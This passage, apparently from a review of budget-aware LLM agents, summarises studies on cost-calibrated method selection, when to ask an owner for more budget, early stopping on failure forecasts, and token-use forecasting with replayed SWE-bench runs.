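An agent can compare methods by their expected gain per unit of budget. In *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent can waste most of its budget if it ignores how much each method uses. Suppose an agent has ten methods for improving a program, and each raises the score by the same amount per step. One method uses 1 unit of budget per step and the others use 10. If the agent ignores this difference when choosing, the 1-unit method can be placed among the ten so that, with a large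 budget, the agent can expect at most 20% of the achievable improvement.

Their own method, CostAda, divides progress by a measure of its cost. At first it credits progress in any line of work, but as the budget runs down, it increasingly favours lines that improve the best result so far. It asks a language model for advice only if the remaining budget covers both the advice and a reserve for testing it. In 13 of 16 combinations of task and model, CostAda matched the best rival's final result with at most half the budget.

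Under a strict limit, the option with the highest gain per unit is not always the best. In the retry example, the basic attempt gains more per unit, but the thorough one is the better choice when exactly 3 units are left.

The agent may also be able to ask for a larger budget, and the timing of the request matters. Suppose the agent has only 1 unit for the task that needs 4 units and succeeds with probability 0.3. If it asks the owner to commit the other 3 units at the start, the owner should refuse, because the expected return of 3 is less than the 4 units needed. But if the agent first uses its own unit and finds that it is on track, the owner can provide 3 units for a result worth 10. Starting is worthwhile if the owner will approve such a request with a probability above $1/(0.3\times7)$, or about 48%.

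A request based on average need can be useless. The robot that needs 2 units if a door is open and 10 if it is closed needs 4 on average, because the door is closed in a quarter of runs. But 4 units are no better than 2, so a robot that has 2 must ask for 8 more to be sure of finishing. If the owner must pay for those 8 units even if they go unused, the request is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 32 units. If unused units are refundable, or if the robot can wait until it finds the door closed, success has to be worth only 8. Asking late is therefore cheaper than buying nonrefundable units in advance, as long as someone can still respond in time.

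### Savings from early stopping

Lin and colleagues say an agent can use an early warning to stop, ask for more resources or change strategy, but they tested only stopping. Their rule ends a run the first time the model answers "impossible". Across the five models, it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and reduced the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The results depend heavily on the environment. The table gives the range of savings across models and the total number of false alarms from all five.

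| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 545 |

Almost all the false alarms came from Warehouse, the simulated trading firm, where the researchers set the cash targets and resource limits after recording the runs. The SWE-bench result is more encouraging for practical use, but the researchers sampled only 512 forecasts per model, from between 712 and 3,715 possible points. A program that requested a forecast after every turn would have more chances to stop a good run by mistake.

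Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on what else the tokens could be used for. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, using 100,000 tokens each, and the rest fail after 200,000. The agent then uses an average of about 233,000 tokens per solved task. If early stopping halves the tokens used in failed runs but lowers the success rate to 57%, the average falls to about 175,000. A company with a queue of similar tasks should accept the lower success rate, but a user with a single important task might not.

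The saving on a real bill could be larger than these figures because they leave out the history that a coding agent rereads on every call. In the introduction's example of 50 calls, stopping halfway saves 71% of the input tokens. However, the figures do not subtract the tokens used to make the forecasts.

False alarms add up over a long run. If a model wrongly answers "impossible" on 3% of turns, and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops a good run of 20 turns is

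$$1-0.97^{20}\approx 46\% .$$

To keep this chance below 5%, the error rate per turn would have to stay below about 0.26%. Lin and colleagues report overall false-alarm rates between 2.2% and 6.6%, yet the success rate fell by at most 4.2 points. The errors were probably concentrated in a few runs, and many runs were much shorter than 20 turns.

The reported false-alarm rates also seem too low for Warehouse. The researchers divided the false alarms by all of the roughly 1,280 forecasts per model, although they had made half of the cases impossible. As a share of forecasts on feasible cases, the rates would be about twice as high, or 28% instead of 14% for GPT-5.2.

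Requiring two alarms in a row before stopping would help if false alarms were independent. With a 3% chance of a false alarm on each turn, the chance of stopping a good 20-turn run would fall from 46% to under 2%. The rule would help much less if the same misunderstanding caused an alarm on every turn of a run.

### What a replay can show

Ouyang and colleagues tested their forecasting program, TokenCast, on 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs from SWE-bench Verified, under seven budgets. After each call, a controller added the tokens used so far to the 5th, 50th or 95th percentile of the forecast for remaining use, and stopped the run if the sum exceeded the budget. For each budget, the researchers chose the percentile that saved the most tokens on other runs while completing at least as many of them as a simple cutoff did. The table compares the controller with that cutoff at three of the budgets.

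| Token budget | Runs completed by both | Average use with cutoff | Average use with forecasts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30.2% | 154,700 | 101,100 | 34.6% |
| 277,000 | 59.7% | 210,400 | 165,000 | 21.6% |
| 604,000 | 89.9% | 280,700 | 258,800 | 7.8% |

The average saving over the seven budgets was 21.3%. The saving comes from ending runs early that would have reached the cutoff anyway, so it shrinks as the budget grows and fewer runs reach the cutoff. At the smallest budget, such runs used about 121,000 of the 154,700 tokens, and the forecasts saved 44% of that amount.

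Stopping early also saves tokens overall only if the forecasts themselves use few tokens. When GPT-5.4 made its own forecasts, they used an average of 166,000 extra tokens per run. Stopping early reduced the tokens spent on the task itself from about 215,000 to 134,000, but the forecasts brought the total to 300,000, well above the total without them. GPT-5.4 also completed fewer runs, 44% compared with 60% without forecasts.

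In this test, a run counts as complete if it reached its recorded end, whether or not it solved the task. The completion rate therefore does not show whether the controller stopped some runs that would have solved their tasks and kept others that failed. The recorded agent did not know about the budgets, so it could not adapt to them.

In the previous section, GPT-5.4 repaired a scientific library in a run that used 243,000 tokens. Under a budget of 234,000 tokens, one of the seven tested, a controller using the central forecast would have stopped that run when the forecast rose to 282,000. The agent's checks passed on the next call, when it had used about 151,000 tokens. In the replay, the stop would count as correct because the recorded run exceeded the budget. But an agent told its limit would have needed to save only about 9,000 tokens on the final steps to deliver the repair.

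Both groups leave the use of forecasts in live runs to future work. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a narrower decision in live runs, namely how long an agent should reason before each action. In most comparisons, agents using its learned stopping rule, StreamStop, succeeded more often than agents with fixed reasoning budgets. Users can adjust one setting to change how many tokens the agent uses, without retraining the rule.
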